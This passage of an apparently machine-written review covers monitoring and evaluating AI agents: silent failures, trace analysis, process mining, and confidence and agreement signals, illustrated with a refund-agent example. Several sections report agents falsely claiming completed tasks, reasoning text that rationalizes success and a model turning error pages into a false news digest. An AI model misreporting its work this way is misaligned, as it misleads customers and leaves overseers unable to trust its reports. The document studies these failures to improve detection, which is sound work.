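M is the variance from lasting differences between models, MT is the variance from models doing better on particular tasks, and MS is the variance from models working better with particular software. E is the remaining variance, t is the number of tasks, and s is the number of software versions tested.

Suppose M is 1, MT is 2, MS is 0.5 and E is 3.3. With 50 tasks and one version of the software, reliability is 0.62. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because the software term, MS, doesn't shrink as tasks are added. Keeping the 50 tasks and testing each model with a second version of the software would raise it to 0.76.

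In the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analyzed individually, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. Rankings of complete agents, meaning a particular model with particular software, were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

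Leaderboards seldom include repeated runs of the same agent on the same task, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate variation between runs from the rest of E. Their high figures for complete agents mean that the ranking would hold up on similar tasks, but they don't show that any agent behaves consistently. The Princeton study did repeat runs, but it used only one version of the software per benchmark, so a model that it found inconsistent might be steadier in other software. A shop choosing a model for its refund agent would learn more from testing each candidate several times in its own software, on its own customers' requests, than from either ranking.

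## Evidence from deployed systems: what conventional monitoring misses

Companies running live agents seldom have a known answer for each request, as a benchmark does, so they rely on monitoring to detect failures. Evidence about how well monitoring works comes from studies of stored traces, accounts of incidents and surveys of people who build agents. Most of the traces come from agents working on test tasks, because companies rarely publish what their live agents did.

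### What conventional monitoring records

Conventional monitoring records whether a service responds, how many requests it handles, how long they take, how many end in errors, and how much processor time and memory they use. When a request passes through several services, the software also stores a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this data, represents a trace as a tree of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a database query, and records how long it took and whether it succeeded. Operators set alerts on these figures, such as one that triggers when more than 1% of requests fail.

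Treating an unfamiliar execution path as a warning assumes that a program has a fixed set of paths. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers use unusual call patterns as warnings in systems built from many small services. The study ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and measured how similar each system's runs were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.86 for which agents called which, but only 0.65 for the order of the calls. An alert on unfamiliar sequences would therefore go off during many ordinary runs.

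Conventional monitoring relies on failures raising errors, as when a service can't reach its database, but an agent that applies the wrong rule returns a normal-looking answer. Operators also expect behavior to change only when somebody changes the code, so they respond to a sudden problem by examining the latest release. A new memory entry or an update to the provider's model can change an agent's behavior without any release.

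Ordinary software doesn't always meet these assumptions either, so agents worsen an existing weakness in monitoring. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) cites research on "gray failures", in which part of a cloud system degrades while the fault detectors report that it is healthy.

### A wrong refund with normal readings

Suppose a customer of the online shop wants to return headphones that arrived 50 days ago because they are uncomfortable. The headphones work, so the 30-day limit applies and the agent should refuse. However, its memory contains the lesson "refund headphones within 90 days", which has lost the condition that the item must be faulty. The agent retrieves the lesson, looks up the order, refunds $60 and thanks the customer. The shop's monitoring might show these readings:

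| Indicator | This run | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Agent and tools responding | Same |
| Failed calls | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Response time | 9 seconds | 6 to 20 seconds |
| Tokens used | 4,100 | 3,000 to 8,000 |
| Processor and memory use | Normal | Normal |
| Trace of known services | Order lookup and payment, both successful | Same |

The payment records are also correct, because the shop did pay the customer $60. The customer has no reason to complain. Business figures wouldn't help much. If the shop issues about 200 refunds a day, the number will typically vary by about 14 from day to day by chance, so four wrong refunds would not stand out.

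To explain the refund, staff would need a trace that contains the text the agent read and wrote as well as the timings.

| Item in the trace | What it would show here |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | The customer wrote "uncomfortable", not "broken" |
| Model version | Whether the provider had changed the model since the shop's last test |
| Retrieved memory | The lesson without its condition, and where it is stored |
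| Tool calls, with arguments and results | A $60 refund with no policy search before it |
| The agent's stated reason | "The order is within the 90-day limit" |

The stated reason is useful for finding the mistaken belief, but it is generated text and may not be the real cause. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a study of agents that wrongly report success, found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning text tended to rationalize the claim that the task was complete instead of checking it. Staff should therefore compare the stated reason with the retrieved memory and the tool calls. Even a complete trace would not prompt anyone to look at this refund.

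### How many failures are silent

Researchers define silent failures differently, which affects how many they count. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines a silent failure as a run that misses its goal without an exception, an error code or a spike in response time. Wu's definition covers any failure whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on, even if the software logged an error message that nobody read.

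Ma and colleagues classified the failures in their experiments and called about 75% of them silent.

| Kind of failure | Share | Would an ordinary error alert go off? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.6% | No |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.7% | No |
| Empty answer | 16.0% | Only if the software checks for empty answers |
| Exception | 6.4% | Yes |
| Timeout | 1.9% | Yes |
| Other | 0.5% | Unclear |

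The study counted empty answers as explicit failures, but a server can return one without an error. Alerts on exceptions and timeouts alone would have caught only about 8% of the failures. The percentages probably won't carry over exactly to current products, because the agents used small models that are now old and another model classified the failures.

The experiments also illustrate why operators still need conventional monitoring. Some runs got stuck in a review loop that contained the right answer but never delivered it. The run-time software recorded these runs as failures because the task never finished, but a model that read only the text afterwards could mistake them for successes.

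Advani studied false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the database shows otherwise. One airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark. The last column of the table is calculated from Advani's figures.

| Type of task | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
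|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | About 0.4% |

The telecom tasks let the simulated customer check the state of the device, so Advani suggests that independent checking may prevent false success. That is plausible, but the telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too. Advani classified the failures by looking for phrases such as "has been processed" in the agent's last message, and human readers agreed with 91.5% of 200 sampled labels. The phrases don't distinguish a refund that never happened from a refund of the wrong amount.

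A shop could catch a missing refund by comparing the agent's closing message with the payment records. That check would pass the refund for the uncomfortable headphones, because the agent did issue the refund it announced. Many companies instead ask a second language model to read the conversation. Advani tried this with five judge models and several prompts. The best combination rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

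Naagarajan and Streif tested whether the length of a run reveals a failure, using 660 runs by weaker models on the older τ-bench, 596 of which failed. A failed run was longer than a successful one 74% of the time on airline tasks but only 46% of the time on retail tasks, where an alert on long runs would have been useless. They also replayed the failed runs to find the agent's earliest change to the database that made success impossible. Only 66 of the 596 had one. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and left no harmful action for an operator to find.

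Some detectors look much more successful. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reached up to 98% accuracy in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, using features such as the number of steps, tools and tokens in a trace. However, they labeled a run as an anomaly if it left the expected path, contained a recorded error, or used any agent or tool more than once. The detector could infer repeated use almost directly from the step and tool counts. This rule would also flag a refund agent that sensibly searched the policy twice. In the larger of their two datasets, 1,245 of the 2,921 anomalies contained recorded errors, which conventional monitoring could have caught. The anomalies that their best detectors missed were mostly short runs that left the expected path without an error or a repeated call, and these are the most similar to the wrong refund.

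Tests of the final result can miss failures too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks on security tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) studied agents that answer questions using images and web searches. Excluding correct answers reached by a faulty path, for example from the wrong evidence, lowered the four models' accuracy by 0.6 to 7.3 percentage points. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1, lost the most, falling from 61.3% to 54.0%.

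Advani cites a larger effect on τ-bench, where 27–78% of the runs the benchmark scored as successes broke some procedure. Friday's refund, which the agent paid before reading the policy, would be one of these runs.

### Finding the mistake in a trace

A trace helps only if somebody can find the mistakes in it. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find them in 148 OpenTelemetry traces from agents doing web research and fixing software. Experts had marked 841 errors in the traces, an average of 5.7 per trace. When asked to identify where each error occurred and what kind it was, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. The researchers had added constraints to the software agent's instructions to provoke mistakes, so the number of errors doesn't show how often agents normally make them.

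Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* with software that judges each step on its own, passes any failure up the tree of spans, and separately checks the whole run for problems such as repeated calls. In one trace, an agent had to find two numbers in a video and made them up. The step-by-step checks found a badly formatted tool call that the whole-run checks missed, while the whole-run checks found the poor search that had left the agent without evidence.

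| Method | Web research traces | Software traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the whole trace | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole trace | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 judges step by step | 61.6% | 63.8% |

These scores are the share of reported errors that matched an expert's label in both location and type. Nearly four in ten of the errors reported by the step-by-step method didn't match, and the scores don't measure how many expert-labeled errors the method missed. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and tested their own product. Their results are good evidence that splitting a trace into steps helps, but much weaker evidence that an operator could rely on the reports without checking them.

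An agent run can succeed despite errors in its trace. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found an average of 2.4 errors per run in 500 correct runs. Alerting on every error would therefore produce many false alarms, even if the software identified the errors perfectly.

Operators also need shared categories for failures so they can count them consistently. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts failures from more than 1,600 runs of seven agent frameworks into 14 types, in three groups: poor specification of the task, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The systems failed 41% to 86.7% of the time, but they used models that are now old, so the categories will probably remain useful longer than the failure rates.

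### Unexpected paths in many runs

Searching individual traces for mistakes won't reveal that an agent regularly takes a path its developers never intended. Process mining, a technique from business management, can reveal such patterns by reconstructing a process from a log of events. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) applied it to a calculator made of three agents: one that split up expressions, one that did the arithmetic with tools, and a manager. They ran the calculator 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5 and logged every tool call with its run, agent and time.

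The map showed that the manager usually did the arithmetic itself, although its instructions told it only to delegate and nobody had assigned it any tools. The calculator agent also sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses because the model had added some to a formula that had none. Fournier and colleagues then asked a language model whether a branch in the map matched anything in the developers' instructions, to separate decisions the developers had specified from accidental variation. Explicitly giving the manager an empty list of tools could stop it from doing the arithmetic itself.

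Fournier and colleagues also calculate that such a map needs at least 299 runs to have a 95% chance of including a path that occurs in 1% of runs, slightly more than the 290 in their experiment. A live agent receives varied requests, so an operator would have to group similar ones before comparing their paths.

*Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) applied process mining to agents that handle orders in a coffee shop. For similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. The order agent also skipped calculating the total. The process map shows the missing steps, but somebody still has to decide whether each omission matters.

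The refund shop could use the same method to find payments made without a prior policy search, which would catch the refund for the uncomfortable headphones. If the agent had searched the policy but still followed the faulty lesson, its path would have looked correct, and the problem would have been visible only in the content of the trace.

### Incidents in one live agent

Wu operates a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages and news summaries. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator stayed normal, even though it had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behavior. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of them.

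In one case, a logging bug saved a web error page where the assistant normally kept information for its summaries. The model read the error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to its owner as a routine digest. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had no such crisis. Wu calls this a "fail-plausible" error because the system turned a fault into a believable false report. Wu argues that the model did what it was trained to do, which was to write fluently about the text in its context. The remedy is therefore to keep error messages out of the context and label where each piece of information came from.

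Other incidents had more ordinary causes:

| Incident | Cause | Source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| False report of a platform crisis | A bug put error messages into the model's context | Memory state |
| Misread model output | The software expected each item on a particular line, but the model sometimes left out a line | Probabilistic output |
| Unfiltered operation for five days | The software looked for a file in three places and it was in a fourth | None |
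| Monitoring script stopped for seven days | Invalid characters in a text crashed the script | None |

Only 4 of the 22 incidents belong to the class in which a model turned bad context into false statements. The largest class, with 8 incidents, covers faulty diagnostic tools and operational mistakes such as skipped deployment steps. Much of what made this agent unreliable could have happened in any software.

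These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Wu didn't count all the runs. Wu also chose only incidents that had a silent phase and a completed investigation, so the collection leaves out crashes that raised an alarm and failures that nobody has found yet. The 70% figure has the same limitation, since mistakes that aren't visible in the output are less likely to be included. The evidence comes from one system, and Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, without independent reviewers.

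*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a follow-up that tried to automate the role of the person who reads the output. During development, the automated observer failed silently ten times. It contaminated its own evidence file, twice confidently but wrongly flagged a mechanism it was supposed to protect, and at one point was connected to the live system but had no effect.

### What practitioners report

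For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 surveyed systems that were already in use or being piloted. When asked for their top challenge, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability.

Teams mostly dealt with this by limiting what agents could do and having people check the work. Of the 60 systems with data on agent steps, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Human checking was the most common way to evaluate an agent, used by 74% of respondents, though only 31 answered that question. Response time, a standard indicator in conventional monitoring, mattered less because 66% of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. One team with an agent for insurance approvals learned about the agent's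 mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants through conferences, an online course and their professional networks, and they don't present the percentages as estimates for the whole industry. The interviews support the narrower conclusion that many teams could not automatically tell whether their agents' work was correct.

Moshkovich and Zeltyn, the IBM researchers who argue that traditional monitoring falls short, write that 60% of users say current analytics tools don't meet their needs. This figure comes from a study in which Moshkovich and colleagues asked 38 practitioners about analyzing agents. Even if the sample were random, its size would leave a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. In the same study, 77% had trouble finding the root cause of problems, and 76% named understanding the agent's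 flow as their top need. The study is reasonable evidence of dissatisfaction among those asked, but it doesn't show how often their tools missed a failure.

The other figure is that only 8% of organizations use dedicated observability platforms. It comes from a blog post on "AI data observability" by Precisely, a company that sells data software. Data observability usually means monitoring whether a company's data is complete, accurate and up to date, so the figure probably describes tools for managing data and can't show how many companies monitor their agents. Moshkovich and Zeltyn don't say how many organizations answered or what the question was.

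### The six-stage process

Moshkovich and Zeltyn propose AgentOps (agent operations), a six-stage process. The table shows this process applied to the faulty lesson about headphones.

| Stage | What the software does | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe behavior | Records model calls, tool calls, memory searches and human input | Stores the lesson and the refund call |
| Collect metrics | Turns the records into numbers | Calculates the share of refunds that followed a policy search |
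| Detect issues | Looks for failures, unusual values and gradual changes | Reports that the share has fallen from 98% to 80% |
| Identify root causes | Compares healthy and failing runs | Finds that the runs without a search had retrieved the same lesson |
| Recommend improvements | Proposes a change | Suggests restoring the missing condition |
| Automate operations | Applies the change if confidence is high, and keeps monitoring | Edits the lesson and watches whether the share recovers |

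This process is untested and depends on someone choosing a suitable metric in advance. A shop that tracked only the number of policy searches might miss the problem if customers began asking more policy questions. The fourth stage is also difficult, as the TRAIL results show. Moshkovich and Zeltyn acknowledge that few existing tools can connect an agent's decisions to the failures they cause.

### Extending existing tools

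An operator could reply that agents need better use of existing tools rather than a new discipline, and most of the evidence supports this. Pathak, Deshpande, Ma, Madvil and their colleagues all worked with OpenTelemetry traces. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) runs process mining on a store of such traces. It groups model calls that share the same standing instructions as equivalent steps, so developers don't have to label them. Established monitoring companies such as Datadog are also adding support for agents. IBM sells a monitoring platform too, Instana, so its researchers' case for a new approach matches the company's commercial interest.

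OpenTelemetry's standard names for recording generative AI, called semantic conventions, developed later than agents did. In March 2025, Moshkovich and colleagues wrote that the conventions focused on single model calls and lacked full support for agents. Later that year, Moshkovich and Zeltyn wrote that agent tracing had no widely adopted conventions and that few tools recorded planning or reflection. By May 2026, Madvil and colleagues could build on the generative AI conventions and use traces from several popular agent frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI.

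Common names make it easier to compare agents and change monitoring software, but Madvil and colleagues point out that the conventions record what happened without assessing whether it was correct. Even if the refund tool reported a successful payment in valid OpenTelemetry format, the shop would still have to compare the payment with its own policy.

### What detailed traces cost

Traces with full content take up far more space than timings. If each step of a 50-step run adds 1,000 tokens to the context, saving the whole prompt at every step takes 1,275,000 tokens, or about 5 megabytes at four bytes per token. Saving only the new text takes about 0.2 megabytes. For 10,000 runs a day, the totals are roughly 51 gigabytes and 2 gigabytes. The smaller version is harder to use because staff have to reconstruct each prompt, including any summary that replaced part of the history.

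Moshkovich and Zeltyn suggest storing a sample of traces and keeping more detail when something unusual happens. This saves space but works badly for silent failures. If the shop kept a random 5% of traces, it would have a 95% chance of losing the trace needed to explain the wrong refund. A rule that kept only unusual runs would also discard it, because the run looked normal. The shop could instead keep every trace that includes a payment and sample the rest. Ma and colleagues warn that detailed recording can also slow the agents down.

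Traces also create privacy risks, because they copy whatever the agent reads. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. Some of the teams they interviewed had contracts that prevented model providers from training on the teams' data. A company that sends its traces to a separate monitoring service would need similar protection there, and would have to delete a customer's details from the traces as well as from its own database.

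Automatic fixes carry a different risk, because an incorrect diagnosis changes the agent itself. For example, monitoring software might detect more complaints after refusals and rewrite the refund agent's instructions to be more generous. Complaints would fall and the software would record an improvement, but the shop would pay more refunds that its policy forbids. Moshkovich and Zeltyn acknowledge that changes are harder to validate when systems adjust their own prompts, code or settings.

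Wu's experience suggests testing the checks as well as the fixes. In Wu's system, 67 checks had run empty commands for months without anyone noticing, and one fix that worked in development failed twice in a day on the live system. Wu now breaks the system deliberately to confirm that each check goes off. The refund shop could similarly add the faulty lesson to a copy of the agent's memory and see whether its monitoring detects the wrong refunds.

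New monitoring software can also run at first without the power to act. In one such trial, described in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, the observer's first run on live data exposed a systematic false alarm. The developers fixed it, and the observer then ran for 26 days without another problem. After they gave it the power to act, it raised no alarms in 12 days. The paper doesn't count those 12 days as a success, because the share of correct alarms can't be measured when there are none.

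## Tests of warning signals: whether a failing run can be spotted in time

Operators can't read every trace, so they need a way to choose which runs to examine. A warning signal is a number that tends to be higher or lower when a run is going to fail. Researchers have tested three that don't require knowing the correct answer: the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, the confidence it states when asked, and the agreement between repeated runs of a task. All three give some indication of failure, but usually too little or too late for operators to rely on them alone.

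### Three signals and what they cost

A common score averages −ln(p) over the tokens the model generated, where p is the probability the model gave each token. In the earlier policy search, "faulty" had a probability of 0.547 and would add 0.60 to the total, while "time", at 0.122, would add 2.10. A high average means that the model often chose tokens it considered unlikely. The model computes these probabilities anyway, but the provider has to return them, and OpenAI doesn't for GPT-6 Astra. Like entropy, the score also rises when the agent is choosing between equally good search terms.

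Stated confidence can be collected from any model that can write a number. Lin and colleagues had their agents write a confidence estimate at every step, while Mehta made one more model call after each run to ask for a rating from 0 to 100. Both methods take little extra computation, but Oh and colleagues point out that stated confidence has no theoretical basis and tends to become inflated as the context fills with noisy tool results.

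Agreement is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If two runs of the refund agent issue a refund and a third refuses, agreement is 0.67. An operator can calculate agreement from the agent's answers alone, but has to pay for every run. Mehta estimates that three runs of a short question-answering agent cost $0.03 to $0.15 per question. Sampling every step several times is expensive on long tasks, since five samples at each step of a 50-step run take 250 generations.

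| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model | None | Every step |
| Stated confidence | The model's text | One line per step, or one call per run | Every step |
| Agreement | Several runs from the same starting state | One full run for each repetition | When the runs finish |

### How well the signals rank failures

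Researchers usually score a signal by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Suppose two failed runs have risk scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and two successful runs have 0.5 and 0.1. The failed run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a signal below 0.5 ranks successful runs as riskier more often than not.

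Oh and colleagues tested signals on τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark, by averaging each one over a whole run.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

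No signal was best in every case. The signals were statistically significantly correlated with success only in GPT-4.1's telecom runs. The figures for Kimi-K2.5 on telecom tasks are especially uncertain because it seldom failed them.

Agreement did better in Mehta's experiment on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several facts. Three models answered 100 questions five times each, and Mehta compared the agreement among their answers with their stated confidence.

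| Model | Agreement | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Adding stated confidence to agreement didn't help any of the models. This is fairly good evidence that agreement is the better signal for short research questions, although it takes five runs to measure. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so their scores don't show that agreement would also beat token probabilities in customer service.

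### Why abstaining works better than voting

An operator who runs a task several times can take the majority answer, or accept an answer only when all the runs agree and otherwise pass the task to staff. The second method is called selective prediction. Mehta simulated both with three runs per question. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Mehta's figures.

| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered | Mistakes per 100 questions, one run | Mistakes per 100 questions, all three agree |
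|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 18.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 20.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 26.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 27.8 | 17.2 |

Voting corrects mistakes that vary from run to run. If an agent had an 80% chance of success on every question and its runs were independent, a majority of three would be right 89.6% of the time. But an agent that makes the same poor search in every run will reach the same wrong answer, and the majority vote will also be wrong.

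Suppose the shop receives 100 refund requests. The agent always gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and on the other 30 it is equally likely to refund or refuse. One run gets 75 right on average, and so does a majority of three, because voting between equally likely options doesn't favor the correct one. If the shop acts only when three runs agree, it decides 77.5 cases on average and gets 63.75 of them right, or 82%. With unlimited runs, it would set aside all 30 variable cases and get 60 of the remaining 70 right, or 86%. It could not do better by adding runs, because every run agrees on the 10 consistent mistakes.

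The higher accuracy means more work for staff. With GPT-5, the operator would avoid about 14 mistakes per 100 questions by handing 45 to staff, but a single run would have answered about 31 of those 45 correctly. With Gemini, the method was barely better than chance. Handing over the 35 questions where its runs disagreed avoided about 11 mistakes, compared with about 10 for 35 questions chosen at random.

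Mehta attributes Gemini's result to a high rate of consistent mistakes, but this doesn't fit well with Mehta's own breakdown. Gemini was consistently wrong on 9% of questions, the same as GPT-5 and less than Claude. On another 19%, Gemini took four or more different paths and its most common answer was wrong. The number of distinct paths was also the best failure signal for Gemini, whereas the variety of answers was the best for the other models. Gemini may therefore have reached the same wrong answer by different routes, which comparing answers would not detect.

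### What three matching runs prove

Three matching answers say little about a single task, even if the method works on average over many. Mehta uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, to bound how far the agreement in k runs may be from its long-run value. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

√(ln(40) ÷ 2k)

The bound on the error in an answer's measured frequency is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. Even if all three runs agree, the agent might give that answer only 22% of the time in the long run. The bound is cautious, but a direct calculation isn't much more reassuring, since an answer the agent gives 37% of the time will appear in all three runs about 5% of the time. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 185 runs.

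The level of agreement between runs also can't be read as the probability of being right. Mehta found that it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 9 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Mehta also tested a method that sets the agreement threshold on 70% of the questions, using their known answers, and applies it to the rest. Plain agreement performed about as well, which Mehta counts as an advantage because it needs no questions with known answers. An operator would still need some of those questions to find out whether three matching runs mean 88% accuracy, as with GPT-5, or 73%, as with Gemini.

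### Checking confidence at every step

A signal that works only on finished runs can't stop a bad refund. Lin and colleagues therefore asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed, and proposed a measure of how accurate these forecasts are. They call it the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), where a checkpoint is one step of one run. The calculation has three stages:

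1. Collect the forecast from every checkpoint, together with whether that run eventually succeeded.
2. Sort the checkpoints into bins by forecast, such as 0.6 to 0.7.
3. In each bin, take the gap between the average forecast and the share of checkpoints whose runs succeeded, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of checkpoints.

TC-ECE = sum over bins of (checkpoints in bin ÷ all checkpoints) × |success rate in bin − average forecast in bin|

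The TC-ECE can be 0 even when the forecasts contain large errors, because the errors can cancel out. Suppose the refund agent forecasts a 60% chance of success at step 1 of 100 runs, and 70 of them succeed. Fifty of the runs reach step 5, where the agent again forecasts 60%, but only 20 of these succeed. Overall, 90 of the 150 checkpoints (60%) belong to successful runs, so the TC-ECE is 0, although the agent was 10 points too pessimistic at step 1 and 20 points too optimistic at step 5.

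Lin and colleagues found this pattern when Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps each. The TC-ECE was 0.125. The forecasts were 17 points too low at step 1, and the error rose at every step until they were 32 points too high at step 6. Recalibrating them against the known results cut the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, so an operator who saw only the lower score would trust the late forecasts too much. The last two steps had fewer than 30 checkpoints each, so the size of their gaps is uncertain, but the upward trend appeared in every resampling of the data.

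The researchers repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model. It answered more questions correctly (72% against 66%), but its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248, and its forecasts were too high at every step.

They also compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, the baseline clearly did better. AUROC here is the chance that a checkpoint from a successful run has a higher forecast than one from a failed run.

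| Forecast | AUROC, Qwen3.5-9B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | TC-ECE, Qwen3.5-9B | TC-ECE, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.533 | 0.293 | 0.209 | 0.650 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.549 | 0.498 | 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Product of the confidence stated for each step | 0.732 | 0.662 | 0.193 | 0.093 |
| Step number only | 0.755 | 0.768 | 0.021 | 0.009 |

The step number helps identify failing runs because successful runs finish early, while failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit. Llama's stated confidence was misleading, since its forecasts were usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. After recalibration, its TC-ECE was almost perfect, but only because the method had replaced nearly every forecast with the average success rate. The forecasts were then accurate on average but didn't help in choosing which runs to check.

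On HotpotQA, by contrast, Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, because most runs were about equally short and the step number carried almost no information. For Qwen2.5-32B the two were close, with AUROCs of 0.591 and 0.562, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Whether stated confidence adds anything therefore depends on the model and the task, and an operator would have to test it on the specific agent.

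The baseline must use only what the operator knows during the run. When Lin and colleagues also gave it the total length of each run, its AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.562 to 0.645. Runs that stopped after three steps succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 13% for those that reached the six-step limit. A live monitor could not use total length, because it is unknown until the run ends.

### How doubt disappears between components

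A warning signal may exist at one step and never reach the next. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where one component makes an uncertain decision and passes on only the result, so the next component treats the decision as more certain than it was. For example, a search tool accepts a query and a payment tool accepts an amount, but neither has a field for uncertainty.

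They illustrate this with two sets of probabilities over three possible queries. The table applies their numbers to the refund agent's policy search.

| Possible search | Confident agent | Doubtful agent |
|---|---|---|
| "refund faulty item" | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| "refund time limit" | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| "damaged in delivery" | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Entropy before the search | 0.33 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Query sent, if the agent takes the likeliest | "refund faulty item" | "refund faulty item" |

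The search tool and any later component that reads the log receive the same query from both agents. Another agent could assess the query for itself, but it could not tell that two other searches had been almost as likely.

Shi and colleagues suggest passing on part of the model's internal activity along with the text. To test whether that activity carries useful information, they had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answer HotpotQA questions with a web search. They sampled 20 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and labeled a question uncertain if the answers were spread over several groups. They then tried to predict the label from the answer alone, and from the answer combined with either a numerical score, a written description of the doubt or the internal activity. Adding the internal activity gave the best predictions.

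This supports the claim that text loses information about doubt. However, the labels record whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were wrong, and Mehta's results include many consistent mistakes. The method also needs compatible components and access to the model's internals, which rules out most agents built on rented models. Shi and colleagues accept that scores and written explanations remain useful where the risk is simple to describe. In another of their comparisons, later components were less overconfident with an uncertainty signal than without one. The shop could use the simplest version by adding a field for doubt to the messages its policy agent sends its payment agent.

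### Carrying doubt forward

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce have the agent write an action, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short explanation at each step, and all three stay in its context. The refund agent might write: "Searched for 'refund time limit'. Confidence 0.6. The customer mentions a fault, so another rule may apply." The model reads this before its next action and may search again instead of refusing the refund.

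If the confidence is below a threshold, the software also makes the agent reconsider before it acts. It generates three new candidate actions in response to the stated concern, and scores each distinct action by adding up the confidence of the matching candidates and dividing by three. Suppose two candidates are another policy search, with confidence 0.8 and 0.7, and the third is an immediate refund, with confidence 0.95. The search scores 0.50 and the refund 0.32, so the agent searches. If the best score is still below the threshold, the software gives the agent its full history and tries again.

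The table gives the success rate and the calibration error, calculated using the lowest confidence stated in a run as the agent's confidence in the whole run.

| Method | Success, ALFWorld | Success, WebShop | Calibration error, ALFWorld | Calibration error, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.255 | 0.329 |
| Several samples, most consistent kept | 69.5% | 37.1% | 0.178 | 0.242 |
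| Doubt kept in the history | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.104 | 0.138 |
| Reconsidering when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.131 | 0.262 |
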